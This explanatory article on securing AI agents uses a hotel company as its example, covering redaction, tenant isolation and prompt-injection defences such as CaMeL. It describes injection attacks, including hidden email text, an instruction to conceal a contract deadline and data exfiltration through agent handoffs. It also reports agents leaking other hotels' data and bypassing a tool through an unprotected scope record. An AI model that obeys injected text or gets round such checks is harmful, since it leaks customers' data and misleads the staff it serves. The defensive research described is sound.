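Even if redaction caught every name and number in Yuki Tanaka's record, the mention of surgery would remain. A taxi driver who received the masked notes and then picked up two sisters at 23:30 would know which of them was about to have an operation.

*RedacBench* (2026) gives the realistic example of an email praising a colleague. A model masked the names but kept the details that the colleague had covered for an absent employee for two months, worked seven days a week and always arrived first. Anyone in that office could work out who it was. The masked email scored 80.8% for usefulness but only 37.2% for security.

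It isn't always clear which facts a detector should remove. Brynjólfsson and colleagues asked 85 people to redact parts of their documents. On average, people masked 89.4% of the items the researchers considered sensitive in any context, but only 47.7% of those whose sensitivity depended on the context. Some people masked nearly all of the context-dependent items, and others masked hardly any.

A detector can't settle that disagreement, so the company has to write its own rule. The hotel company might decide that health details never leave the hotel. The safest way to apply that rule to a taxi booking is to build the request from separate fields for the time, pick-up point and number of passengers, and never give the taxi tool the notes.

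### The cost of redacting too much

Removing more text lowers the risk of a leak, but at some point the agent can no longer do its job. Xia and Park tested this on 200 tasks in which agents had to use details such as file paths:

| What the model received | Tasks completed, across four models |
|---|---|
| The original text | 93.5–100% |
| Generic labels in place of sensitive values | 2.5% |
| Placeholders that show the type of value | 20.5–38.5% |
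| SlotGuard's placeholders | 89.5–100% |

If redaction replaces a file path with the word "PATH", the model can't tell which file to open. SlotGuard keeps the useful parts of a path, such as the folder's role and the file type, and hides the names of people and clients. It also replaces passwords and keys with fake ones in the same format, so that commands still look complete.

These tasks depended on file paths far more than a hotel's correspondence does, so 2.5% is an extreme result. But the hotel agent would have the same problem if the software masked booking numbers, because it could no longer look up a booking.

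Less drastic redaction can also lower an agent's task success. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) reports on a research agent that read private documents and searched the web. When software removed from the agent's searches only the names seen in the private documents, the agent succeeded on 57.5% of its tasks and had a privacy leakage rate of 2.0%. Removing every name, including harmless ones, reduced leakage to 1.1% and success to 52.6%.

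Detection errors make redaction more disruptive to an agent's work. In *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), agents operated phone apps from screenshots in which software had masked private information. They completed fewer tasks even when the masks were supposed to leave everything the task required visible, partly because the detector covered some of that information by mistake.

A company therefore needs to measure both kinds of error. Yashwant and colleagues recommend a small test set in which each text has a list of values to remove and a list of terms to keep. The hotel company would put passport numbers on the first list and arrival times on the second, and staff would rerun the test whenever they changed a pattern or a detector.

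## Shared databases: keeping one customer's data from another

In a tenant boundary failure, one customer of a shared system receives another customer's data. The hotel company keeps every hotel's bookings in one database, so a failure could show the Harbour's front desk the guests of a hotel with a different owner. Redaction can remove a passport number from a booking, but it wouldn't prevent this failure because it doesn't check whose booking it is.

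### Why the usual check is too weak for an agent

Most shared services keep tenants apart by having the caller name a tenant, checking that the caller is entitled to it, and then filtering the query. With this check, `get_reservations` would take a `hotel_id` from the caller and refuse any hotel the user has no right to see.

*The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) argues that this design depends on the caller being an ordinary program. A booking screen sends the identifier of whichever hotel the user has opened, and an attacker would have to change the program or steal a credential to make it send another. An agent's model chooses the identifier based on everything in its context, which may include a stranger's email. If the email leads the model to name a different hotel that the user is also entitled to access, the check passes.

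This is a version of the confused deputy problem, in which someone gets a more privileged program to misuse its authority. Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988 after a case involving a compiler that could write to a protected directory. A user without that permission specified the billing file in that directory as the compiler's output file, and the compiler overwrote the company's billing records.

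The usual remedies either make the deputy check whose authority it is using or give it access only to the specific resource the requester may use. Baig and colleagues call a language model a "stochastic deputy" because its choices vary between runs and it reads instructions and data through the same channel. They conclude that the model can't be trusted to do this check, and that testing doesn't solve the problem, because a hundred successful trials show only that failures are fairly rare.

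Suppose a manager runs three of the company's hotels, the Harbour, the Station and the Garden, and asks the agent to prepare a report for the Harbour's owner. The database holds 4,000 bookings for the Harbour, 6,000 for the Station and 10,000 for the Garden. The report needs only the Harbour's, but the server will accept a call for any of the three:

Reachable rows = Rows(Harbour) ∪ Rows(Station) ∪ Rows(Garden)

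A misled agent can generally reach the data of every tenant its credential covers. Here that is 20,000 bookings, five times what the report could need. The server would still refuse a call for a fourth hotel, so the check does some good, but it restricts the agent only to the data the manager's job covers, which is more than the task needs.

The manager may read all 20,000 bookings, but the Harbour's owner may not. If the report includes the Station's figures, the company has disclosed one customer's data to another, even though every call passed the check.

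### Taking the choice away from the model

Baig and colleagues' remedy is mainly to remove the tenant identifier from the tool's arguments, read it from a signed credential instead, and apply the tenant filter in a layer below the tool, where no tool can leave it out.

After the first change, the input schema of `get_reservations` would look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
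    "arrival_date": { "type": "string", "description": "YYYY-MM-DD" }
  },
  "required": ["arrival_date"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

An attacker can still trick the model into asking for the wrong date, but no valid call can name the Station.

The server now needs another way to identify the hotel. In Baig and colleagues' design, it reads the hotel from a token signed by the company's identity provider. The model can't change the token without invalidating the signature, and a gateway discards any identity details that the client puts in the request headers.

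The code that reads the token also needs care. During development, the team found that its parser accepted digits from other scripts, such as Arabic-Indic numerals. An administrator could therefore create two groups that looked different but gave access to the same tenant.

The third change protects against developers forgetting a filter. If each tool adds its own filters, 30 tools that read 20 tables need up to 600 of them. A missing filter causes no error, so the tool appears to work while it returns other tenants' rows.

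These changes don't fully solve the manager's problem. The manager's token lists three hotels, so a query filtered by that token returns bookings from all three. Baig and colleagues acknowledge that their design limits an agent only to what its credential covers, which may be more than one session should use. For tools that work on a single tenant, they suggest that the agent first choose a tenant from a list of those the user may access. But if the model makes that choice, an attacker can influence the choice again.

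The hotel company can avoid this by issuing a narrower credential for each task, as it did for the check-in email. When the manager opens the Harbour's page and starts the report, the application requests a token for the Harbour alone. If the manager wants to compare hotels, they can select all three on the screen and get a token that covers them for that task.

### Enforcing the filter in the database or in the application

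With row-level security, the database itself decides which rows each query may see. This is how it could work in PostgreSQL, a widely used database:

```sql
-- Once, when the company sets up the table
ALTER TABLE reservations ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY current_hotel ON reservations
  USING (hotel_id = current_setting('app.hotel_id'));

-- On every request
BEGIN;
SELECT set_config('app.hotel_id', 'harbour', true);
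SELECT guest_name, room FROM reservations
WHERE arrival_date = '2026-12-11';
COMMIT;
```

The server takes the value `'harbour'` from the verified token. The query for bookings no longer specifies a hotel, because the database applies the policy to every row. If the server doesn't set the hotel, the query fails or returns nothing.

The server's account must not be exempt from the policy. By default, PostgreSQL exempts administrators and a table's owner, and the credential in the Supabase demonstration also bypassed row-level security. The model must not be able to write its own SQL either, because anyone who can run SQL on this connection can change `app.hotel_id`. Microsoft's SQL Server can lock the equivalent setting until the connection closes.

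MySQL has no row-level security, but a company can get most of the same protection from views, which are stored queries that behave like tables. The company gives the server's account access to filtered views but not to any of the underlying tables, so a query that names an underlying table fails.

Teams that can't change the production database can instead send every query through a single application module that adds the filter. In Baig and colleagues' version, the module can't build a query without a list of permitted tenants, and it rejects raw SQL. However, the module's database account can still read every row, so the protection works only if all code goes through the module.

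| | Enforcement by the database | Single checkpoint in the application |
|---|---|---|
| What applies the filter | Row-level security or views | The module that builds queries |
| What the company must change | The production database | Only the application |
| If a developer forgets the filter | The database applies it anyway | The module adds it, or rejects raw SQL |
| If code bypasses the normal path | The database refuses, or returns only permitted rows | The code can read every tenant's data |

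The last row is the best reason to prefer the database. The checkpoint is still a large improvement over separate filters in every tool, and Baig and colleagues use it in their production system. They tested the views only on a local copy, where the database blocked direct access to the tables.

The checkpoint was also slower in their measurements. For a user with 20 tenants, its query took a median of 10.1 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds for a query written the way the views would run it. Most of the difference probably came from a missing index, which the team couldn't add to the copy of the database it was testing. A company that adds a tenant filter to every query should first check that its indexes support that filter.

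### The 373-trial experiment

Baig and colleagues tested whether the tool's design changes what data an agent can reach. They ran 373 trials with eight model configurations from five providers. The agent acted for a user who was entitled to see data from three hotels but was working in one, and the researchers counted a leak whenever a tool returned data from another hotel. They took the results from the server's log rather than from what the agent reported.

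The experiment compared three set-ups. One used a tenant argument with a correct entitlement check, one removed the argument, and one kept it but added a standing instruction never to retrieve another hotel's data. In the trials below, the user made a plausible business request for another hotel's figures, for example to compare properties:

| Set-up | Trials | Observed attempts to read another hotel's data | Leaks through the tool |
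|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant argument | 41 | 26 | 26 |
| No tenant argument | 56 | 24 | 0 |
| Tenant argument and prompt rule | 33 | 0 | 0 |

When the tool had a tenant argument, the server fulfilled every attempt. The 15 trials without an attempt all used versions of GPT-5.6, while Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two small open models made an attempt in every trial. The 63% leak rate therefore depends heavily on which models the researchers included.

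Calling these 26 results leaks is also debatable, because the user who made the request was entitled to the data, and a real manager comparing hotels would want the agent to comply. The trials do show that the entitlement check can't keep an agent to one hotel's data when the user has rights to several. That matters if the request comes from a hostile email or the answer goes to someone else.

Without the argument, no request for another hotel passed through the tool. In 12 of the 56 trials, however, the agent bypassed the tool because the test had left the record of permitted scope unprotected. Removing the argument is therefore enough only if that record is also protected. In a separate check, the production server, which requires a signed token, rejected all seven kinds of missing, altered or invalid credentials that the researchers tried.

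The prompt rule also did well, with no leaks in 33 trials, though the 95% confidence interval for the leak rate extends to 10%. Fifteen of those trials used GPT-5.6, which had made no attempts even without the rule. The evidence that the rule helps comes from Claude, which leaked in all 18 trials without it and none of 18 with it. For Claude alone, the upper limit is about 18%. The researchers didn't test the rule on GPT-5.4 mini or Gemini.

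They also tried openly hostile instructions, some in the user's message and others in a guest's note. With the tenant argument and no prompt rule, these caused leaks in 46 of 132 trials:

| Models | Leaks |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 26 |
| GPT-5.6, three versions | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 18 of 36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27 of 36 |
| Two small open models | 1 of 4 |

The other two set-ups had no leaks in 108 trials with hostile instructions, but those trials used only Claude and GPT-5.6, which had resisted the same instructions without any extra protection. The stronger reason to remove the argument is that a valid call then can't name another hotel.

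The study covers only one hotel-management system, and three of the four authors work for Fandaqah, the company that operates it. The exact rates may not carry over to other systems or newer models. The argument about the union of entitlements doesn't depend on those rates, because it follows from how the entitlement check works.

### Joined tables and reused connections

A query can filter one table correctly and still leak data from another. Suppose Yuki Tanaka first stayed at the Station, which recorded her phone number in a guest registry that all the hotels share. She later books a room at the Harbour, and the new booking points to the old record. If the agent's query filters the bookings but not the registry, it will show the Harbour the phone number the Station collected.

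In the database that Baig and colleagues studied, about two fifths of the relationships between tables crossed a tenant boundary at least once. In the worst relationship, 15.72% of rows did, and every crossing record they inspected there contained a name and a telephone number. Their checkpoint therefore filters every table in a query. For the same reason, a company that uses row-level security needs a policy on each table.

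Stricter filters can make answers incomplete. The Harbour may now see a booking with no guest name, so the company would have to give the Harbour its own copy of the details it needs. In one large table, more than three quarters of the rows had no tenant recorded, so the filter hid them from everyone. That is safer than showing them to everyone, but an agent asked for a total would give a wrong number, with no indication that rows were missing.

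Database connections can also carry one customer's permissions into another customer's request. Servers often keep connections open and reuse them, because opening one takes time. If a connection still has the first customer's permissions when the server reuses it for a second customer, the second customer's staff receive the first customer's data, even though the query is correct.

Baig and colleagues prevented this by opening a new connection for every request. Each one took 638 milliseconds to open, compared with about 30 for a typical query, although their test connection ran through a VPN and would have been faster within one data centre. They now think reusing connections and resetting the scope for each request would be better. In the PostgreSQL example, the final `true` in `set_config` makes the hotel setting expire at the end of the transaction, so the next request can't inherit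 it.

### Caches, search indexes and agent memory

Data can also cross between tenants without a new database query, for example when the server caches tool results. Because the tenant argument has been removed, the Harbour and the Station now make identical calls to `get_reservations` for the same date. A cache keyed only on the tool's name and arguments would give the Station the Harbour's arrivals, so the company has to add the hotel from the verified token to the cache key.

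Companies that run language models also have caches. To save computation, a model server can keep its intermediate results for a piece of text and reuse them when another request begins with the same text. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of MCP security, describes research in which one user could infer parts of another's prompt by detecting this reuse. Few hotel companies could fix this themselves, but they can ask their provider whether it shares these caches between customers.

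Search indexes are a more immediate concern for `read_inbox`. A similarity search finds the closest match, and a letter to the Station may match a question from the Harbour better than any of the Harbour's own letters. The same problem affects agent memory. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) reports an experiment with synthetic users in which a shared memory returned other users' entries. Separate stores, a filter on the owner, and an ownership check on the results could each block this.

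The filter has to cover every way of reading the data. In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) tested a live commercial memory service that some of them had built. The service checked the tenant correctly, but when an agent fetched an item by its identifier, the service did not enforce the limits between groups of agents within that tenant. The operator fixed this the next day, and all 36 attempts to repeat the forbidden read then failed.

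Search had a similar weakness, returning items outside the searching agent's permitted scope in 72 of 164 cases, although a separate test of the same service found no leaks between groups in 80 searches. If the hotel company signed up as a single tenant and made each hotel a group, the service could show one hotel's data to another even while keeping the company's data from other companies.

Software can also lose the record of who owns data when it derives new data from it. *Entity-Collision* (2026) describes a memory system that extracted facts from a user's conversations but saved them without an owner. The system treated ownerless facts as shared, so other users could read them. The developers found the bug before it affected any outside users, and fixed it with one line of code that copied the owner from the original data. Summaries and extracted facts need the same tenant label as their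 source.

Shared memory can cause errors even when it contains no secrets. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) call this unintentional cross-user contamination in *No Attacker Needed*. For instance, if the Harbour's staff tell the agent that late check-in ends at midnight, the agent might later repeat that to a guest of the Station, where the desk closes at ten.

### Failures in real products

Asana, which makes project-management software, released an MCP server on 1 May 2025. On 4 June it discovered a bug that could have shown one organisation's data to MCP users at another. UpGuard (2025), a security company, quotes Asana's notice to customers: "This was not a result of a hack or malicious activity on our systems." The exposure was limited to projects, tasks and other items within each MCP user's permissions. There was no sign that anyone had exploited the bug or viewed the data.

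Asana took the server offline and fixed the code. Its public status page described the outage as maintenance from 5 June until 16 June, according to the copy in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025). The server returned on 17 June. SANS NewsBites' *Experimental MCP Server Exposed Asana Data* (2025) reports that Asana also reset every connection, so customers had to reconnect by hand.

Asana notified customers on 16 June and asked them to review what they had recently accessed and delete anything that belonged to someone else. Asana could fix its own server, but it had to rely on customers to delete any copies they held.

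The notice did not explain the bug, so we can't tell whether a tenant argument caused the incident. But Asana's current design does let an agent reach whatever its user may see. According to Asana's *MCP Tools Reference*, its MCP connections have no narrower permission scopes, and each token requests access to every available tool.

A later bug affected the official MCP software kit for TypeScript. OSV's *CVE-2026-25536* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, states that versions 1.10.0 to 1.25.3 could send one client's response to another if the clients shared a server object. Clients number their messages with a simple counter, so two clients can easily use the same number. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-25536* explains that the shared object could then send a response to the wrong connection. Version 1.26.0 fixed the problem.

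Row-level security would not have prevented that leak. The database could return the right rows for the Harbour, and the server could then deliver them to the Station. A company also has to keep tenants apart when the server returns results, for example by creating a separate server object for each request.

Data can also leak between customers through less obvious shared infrastructure. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* reports that Check Point Research found a shared internal service that could expose one ChatGPT user's connected data to another, and that OpenAI has closed this route.

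Other servers have had more basic flaws. Akamai's *One Is a Fluke, 3 Is a Pattern* describes a review of about 300 official MCP servers that found serious problems in three widely used ones, including missing authentication and unsafe handling of database queries.

### Testing with planted records

A company can look for these failures by planting a unique, harmless marker in each tenant's data and checking whether it appears in another tenant's results. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends this to detect text left over from an earlier session, and Margalit and colleagues used similar markers to test their memory service.

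The hotel company could add an invented guest with an unusual name to each hotel's data. An automated test would sign in as the Harbour and try to find the Station's guest through the booking tool, the mailbox search and the agent's memory. It should run some requests for both hotels at the same time, because a misrouted response or reused connection may not show up when only one hotel is active. It should also check that the Harbour can find its own invented guest, since a server that returned nothing to anyone would otherwise pass.

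## Untrusted content: prompt injection and content isolation

Any tool that returns text written by outsiders can deliver a prompt injection, which is an instruction hidden in that text. A tenant filter doesn't prevent this. Even if it returns only the Harbour's bookings, the notes may contain a hostile instruction typed by one of the Harbour's guests. Defences range from warning the model about such text, which is the weakest, to keeping the text away from the model that decides what to do, which is the strongest.

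### Where outsiders' text gets in

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list web pages, PDFs, emails, support tickets and code repositories among the things an attacker may control. Most people would expect hostile text on a web page. They are less likely to expect it in a company's own systems, although outsiders write much of what those systems store:

| Source | Why it looks internal | How outsiders' text gets in |
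|---|---|---|
| Support tickets | Only staff can open them | Customers write them |
| Calendar entries | They are in an employee's own calendar | Whoever sends an invitation writes its title and description |
| Guest notes | They come from the bookings database | Guests type them into a form |
| Files on a shared drive | An employee saved them there | A supplier or customer wrote the document |
| The agent's saved notes | The agent wrote them | The agent copied or summarised any of the above |

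The injected text may also be somewhere staff rarely look. In *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering*, Gore (2026) hid test instructions in Word comments and file metadata as well as in the body of documents. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a public contest in which attackers could place text in customer reviews, code comments, and the sidebars and advertisements of web pages.

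### A harmless injection in the inbox

Suppose the Harbour's front desk asks the agent to summarise the morning's email. One sender asks whether the hotel has parking. Below the signature, in white text on a white background, the sender also asks any AI assistant reading the message to mention that the weather is lovely.

1. The model requests `read_inbox`, and the mail server returns 12 messages as plain text. The white letters now look the same to the model as all the others.
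2. The host adds the messages to the context, after the front desk's request.
3. The model writes the summary. It may ignore the added sentence, point it out, or follow it.
4. If the model follows it, the receptionist gets an accurate summary with a cheerful remark about the weather, and has no reason to suspect anything.

The sender needed only the hotel's email address, and a harmful request can arrive the same way. In one of Dziemian and colleagues' scenarios, a fake marketing email contains instructions to mark a message about an important contract deadline as read and leave it out of the assistant's summary. No data leaves the company, but the user misses the deadline. In most of the contest's scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final answer gave no sign of it.

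An attacker doesn't have to choose a victim. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 points out that they can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and reach every agent that summarises one of them.

### Marking the text and training the model

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to help a model recognise untrusted text. Spotlighting marks or encodes the text to make its origin clear. Sandwich prompting repeats the user's request after the text. Both are easy to add to an existing agent, but hostile instructions still reach the model, and the defence depends on the model not following them.

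Developers also train models to resist injections, often using a collection of attacks that work. A bigger collection isn't always better. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers used two automated attack tools to retrain a small model, Qwen3-4B. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282.

The researchers then tried three new attacks on 40 tasks in which simple attacks had already fooled the original model. At worst, the version trained on the larger collection followed the injection in 19 tasks, compared with 11 for the other version. The test was small, but three of the researchers' four set-ups showed the same pattern. They think the larger collection mostly repeated a few tricks in different words.

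Their own method rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the model to check whether each action serves the user's request. After this training, standard attacks succeeded in fewer than 0.5% of attempts on AgentDojo. Attackers who rewrote their text over about 250 tries still succeeded in up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks.

### Filtering with detectors

A detector checks a tool's result for injected instructions before the agent acts on it. Anthropic's detectors, which it calls probes, reduced the share of successful attack attempts in its hardest coding test from 56.87% to 12.80% for Fable 5.1. For Claude Sonnet 5 without extended reasoning, the share fell only from 40.30% to 37.51%.

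When a detector called PromptGuard flags text, it discards the whole email or document, so the hotel would lose the guest's question about parking along with the remark about the weather. According to Help Net Security, an agent protected this way completed the user's real task only 16.19% of the time under one of the attacks on Qwen3-4B.

Detectors can also be difficult to run. Gore evaluated several content filters for coding agents but dropped them before the final tests because they were not mature enough and created too much technical overhead.

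### Attackers who adapt

Researchers often test a defence against a fixed set of known attacks, but a real attacker can study the defence, try an attack, and revise the injected text based on the result.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used this adaptive approach to attack 12 published defences against prompt injection or jailbreaking, including both marking and training methods. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

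The researchers gave themselves plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be beaten at all, so their 90% does not predict how often ordinary criminals will succeed. But it is a good reason to distrust a near-zero attack success rate measured only against a fixed set of attacks.

### A separate reader with no tools

Isolation limits what hostile text can change, even if the text misleads a model. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes dividing the work between two models. The first, which we can call the planner, takes the user's request and can use tools, but never sees untrusted text. That text goes to the second model, the reader, which has no tools.

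The software stores the reader's answer under a name such as `$summary-1`. The planner can have the software display `$summary-1` to the user without receiving its contents. The reader may follow an injection in the email, but it can't send anything or open another mailbox.

The developer can restrict the reader further by allowing only certain types of answer. Ordinary code rejects anything else:

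| What the reader may return | Possible values | What a hostile email could still do |
|---|---|---|
| One of five categories | 5 | Get a complaint filed as marketing |
| A time of day, to the minute | 1,440 | Give the wrong arrival time |
| An email address | Practically unlimited | Redirect a reply to the attacker |
| A written summary | Practically unlimited | Carry an instruction to the next model that reads it |

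A choice among five categories carries at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits of information, and a time of day carries about 10.5 bits, which is too little to encode an instruction in either case. An address also has a fixed format, but checking the format is not enough because the attacker needs only one particular address.

These restrictions also limit what the agent can do. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) describes a paper by 11 researchers who openly accept this trade-off. Their designs deliberately prevent an agent from solving arbitrary tasks.

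### How CaMeL works

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", in 2025. It combines a planner and a reader with software that tracks where each value came from.

The tracking fixes a weakness in the simpler two-model design. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The planner never sees the notes, so an attacker can't change the plan. But an attacker who can write in the notes can get the reader to return a different address, and the agent will then send the document to the attacker.

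Here is how CaMeL could handle a request at the Harbour. The receptionist types, "Find the arrival time in the latest email and send it to porter@harbour.example." From this request and the descriptions of the tools, the planner writes a short program in a restricted form of Python:

```python
email = read_inbox(latest=1)
arrival = ask_reader("When does the guest arrive?", email, output=Time)
send_email(to="porter@harbour.example", body=f"Guest arrives at {arrival}")
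```

An interpreter runs the program and attaches to each value a tag, called a capability, that records the value's source and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a policy the company wrote. In this example, the policy always allows reading the inbox, but allows `send_email` only if the recipient's address comes from a trusted source and the recipient may read the content.

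| Line | Result | Source on the tag | What the interpreter does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The full email | An outsider | Allows the read and hides the text from the planner |
| 2 | 23:30 | An outsider, because it came from the email | Accepts the answer because it is a valid time |
| 3 | A message to the porter | Address from the receptionist, time from an outsider | Sends it, because the address is trusted and the porter may read guests' email |

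Suppose the email also contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The planner has already written the program and never receives that instruction. The reader processes it but can only return a time.

If the receptionist instead says, "Send our parking instructions to the address in the email," the address in line 3 comes from the reader, so its tag shows an outsider as the source. The interpreter blocks the call or asks the receptionist to approve it. The simpler two-model design would have sent the message.

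CaMeL can also improve privacy. The reader's task is easier than the planner's, so a smaller model on the company's own computers can do it. The planner's provider then receives the receptionist's request but not the guests' emails.

### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). The usual objection is that it also stops legitimate work. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives its completion rate on the benchmark as 67%.

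*SecureClaw* (2026) later reported a much lower completion rate for CaMeL. In a run of the released code on the full benchmark, none of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks (30%). The paper's own system completed 59. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL to their test software, which may partly explain the difference between 67% and 30%.

Some of the drawbacks come from the policies. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of banking tasks CaMeL completed. People also have to write and maintain the policies, and frequent approval requests tire users just as consent screens do.

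Planning in advance also makes tasks harder to complete. An ordinary agent can read a tool's result before deciding what to do with it, but CaMeL's planner must write code for a result it will never see. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add an exact description of every tool's output before CaMeL performed reasonably. Even then, and with no policies switched on, its completion rate on a multi-agent benchmark was an average of 21.6 percentage points lower. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the drop was 13.4 points.

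Some requests can't be planned in advance. If the receptionist says, "Do whatever the guest asks," the right steps depend on the guest's email. Sequeira and Iqbal cite a test of open-ended tasks in which CaMeL completed none.

This is a serious problem for a support agent, because much of its work starts with a guest's request. The hotel company could avoid it by having a reader sort each email into one of five categories, such as a parking question or a late arrival. Code would then run a plan a developer wrote for that category. Unusual requests would go to a person.

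### Improvements in 2026

CaMeL was designed for a single agent, and its protection can fail when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents that each used CaMeL. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack, but the applicant database contained an instruction to send the data to an outside email address.

The first two agents kept to their plans. But the coordinating agent put the summary into its message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as its user's request. Its planner read the injected instruction as part of that request and added a step that emailed the data to the outsider.

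The researchers' fix gives each agent two separate inputs, one for trusted instructions and one for data that its planner can't see. The interpreter refuses to let any tool result into the first. They tested this with five models and 949 attacked tasks per model:

| Protection | Average share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| CaMeL in each agent | 0.2% |
| CaMeL with separate inputs for instructions and data | 0.0% |

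Using separate inputs reduced task completion by only another 3.2 points on the benchmark with several agents, or 0.85 points for the two strongest models.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks the whole plan before any tool runs. The plan is a program, and the software traces every path through it and compares each path with the company's rules. If a plan would send a message to an address taken from other people's messages, the software rejects it and reports which step broke the rule, so the planner can repair it. Checking the plan first saves time and avoids leaving a task half finished. The software simplifies loops to keep the analysis manageable, so it sometimes rejects safe plans.

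Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL updates a value's tag only in the branch of a program that runs. A value that stays the same because the program skipped a step can therefore reveal a secret while still tagged "public". They built a replacement and used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that its tracking does not have this gap. An agent built on it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks in AgentDojo's banking tasks, and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without policy checks.

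Other researchers have extended the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen, for which planning ahead seems especially hard. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that the strongest models kept up to 57% of their performance with five attempts at each task.

### What still gets through

Isolation stops an outsider from adding steps to the plan, but the outsider still supplies the data. The sender of the email can falsely claim to arrive at 03:00, or trick the reader into returning 03:00 when the email says 23:30. Either way, the porter gets the wrong time even though every check passes.

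A false value can do more damage if the plan depends on it. Suppose the planner writes a program that releases a room if the guest has cancelled. Anyone who can make the reader return "cancelled" can then get the room released without adding a step to the program. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* calls this branch steering. A value in the right format may still be false, so the hotel can reduce the risk by confirming a cancellation with the guest at the address already on file.

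Hostile text can also reach a person. If the reader's summary repeats an instruction to send a payment to a new account, the receptionist may follow it. Tallam and Miller suggest checking the agent's answers for suspicious links and instructions. Sequeira and Iqbal's defence doesn't cover false summaries or harmful links in answers, because neither involves a tool call that their software could block. The application could at least display an outsider's text as a quotation and name the sender.

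Secrets can also leak through a program's behaviour. Tallam and Miller give the example of a loop that fetches a web page n times, where n is a secret number. Each request is harmless, but whoever runs the website can learn the number by counting them.

### How often attacks succeed against current models

Many agents have no isolation and depend mainly on the model's own resistance. The security company Gray Swan measures this resistance with a benchmark, which it built with model developers and two government bodies, CAISI in the US and the UK's AI Security Institute. Gray Swan selected 1,804 attacks from its public contests and tried them in 37 scenarios. Anthropic published these results in September 2026:

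| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | – | 9.2% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash had the best result of any model from another company. Most of the others had rates between 24% and 53% after 15 attempts. Fable 5.1 did best in the tool-calling scenarios, which are most like the hotel agent's work, with a rate of 0.0% after 15 attempts. Its rate was 4.1% when it operated a computer through the screen.

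The results depend heavily on which attacks the benchmark contains. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports a July rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts. By September the benchmark had nine new scenarios and 670 new attacks, and the same model's rate was 4.8%. In the later test, some requests also went to an older model for safety reasons, but Anthropic found no sign that this made the results worse.

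### Why the number of attempts matters

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each injection attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the success rate per attempt falls to 0.1%, that chance is about 10% for 100 attempts and 63% for 1,000. An attacker can therefore offset a tenfold reduction in the model's failure rate by sending about ten times as many emails, which costs very little.

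Real attempts aren't fully independent. The formula predicts that Opus 5's 0.4% would rise to 5.8% after 15 attempts, slightly more than the measured 4.8%. The gap makes sense if some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Identical emails to a thousand agents that use the same model are also likely to succeed or fail together. But attackers can learn from their failures, and they can practise on their own copy of an agent, where the hotel company won't see them.

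In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, 464 participants made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each model, the number of successes rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so the attackers did not run out of ideas. The participants had an advantage over most real attackers because they could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. The models are now about a year old.

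Anthropic also tests its newer models against Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trains on the test scenarios themselves. It gets 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. A stronger version introduced in September produced these results:

| Model, with extended reasoning | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success | The same with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
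| Claude Opus 5 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 | 35 of 40 |

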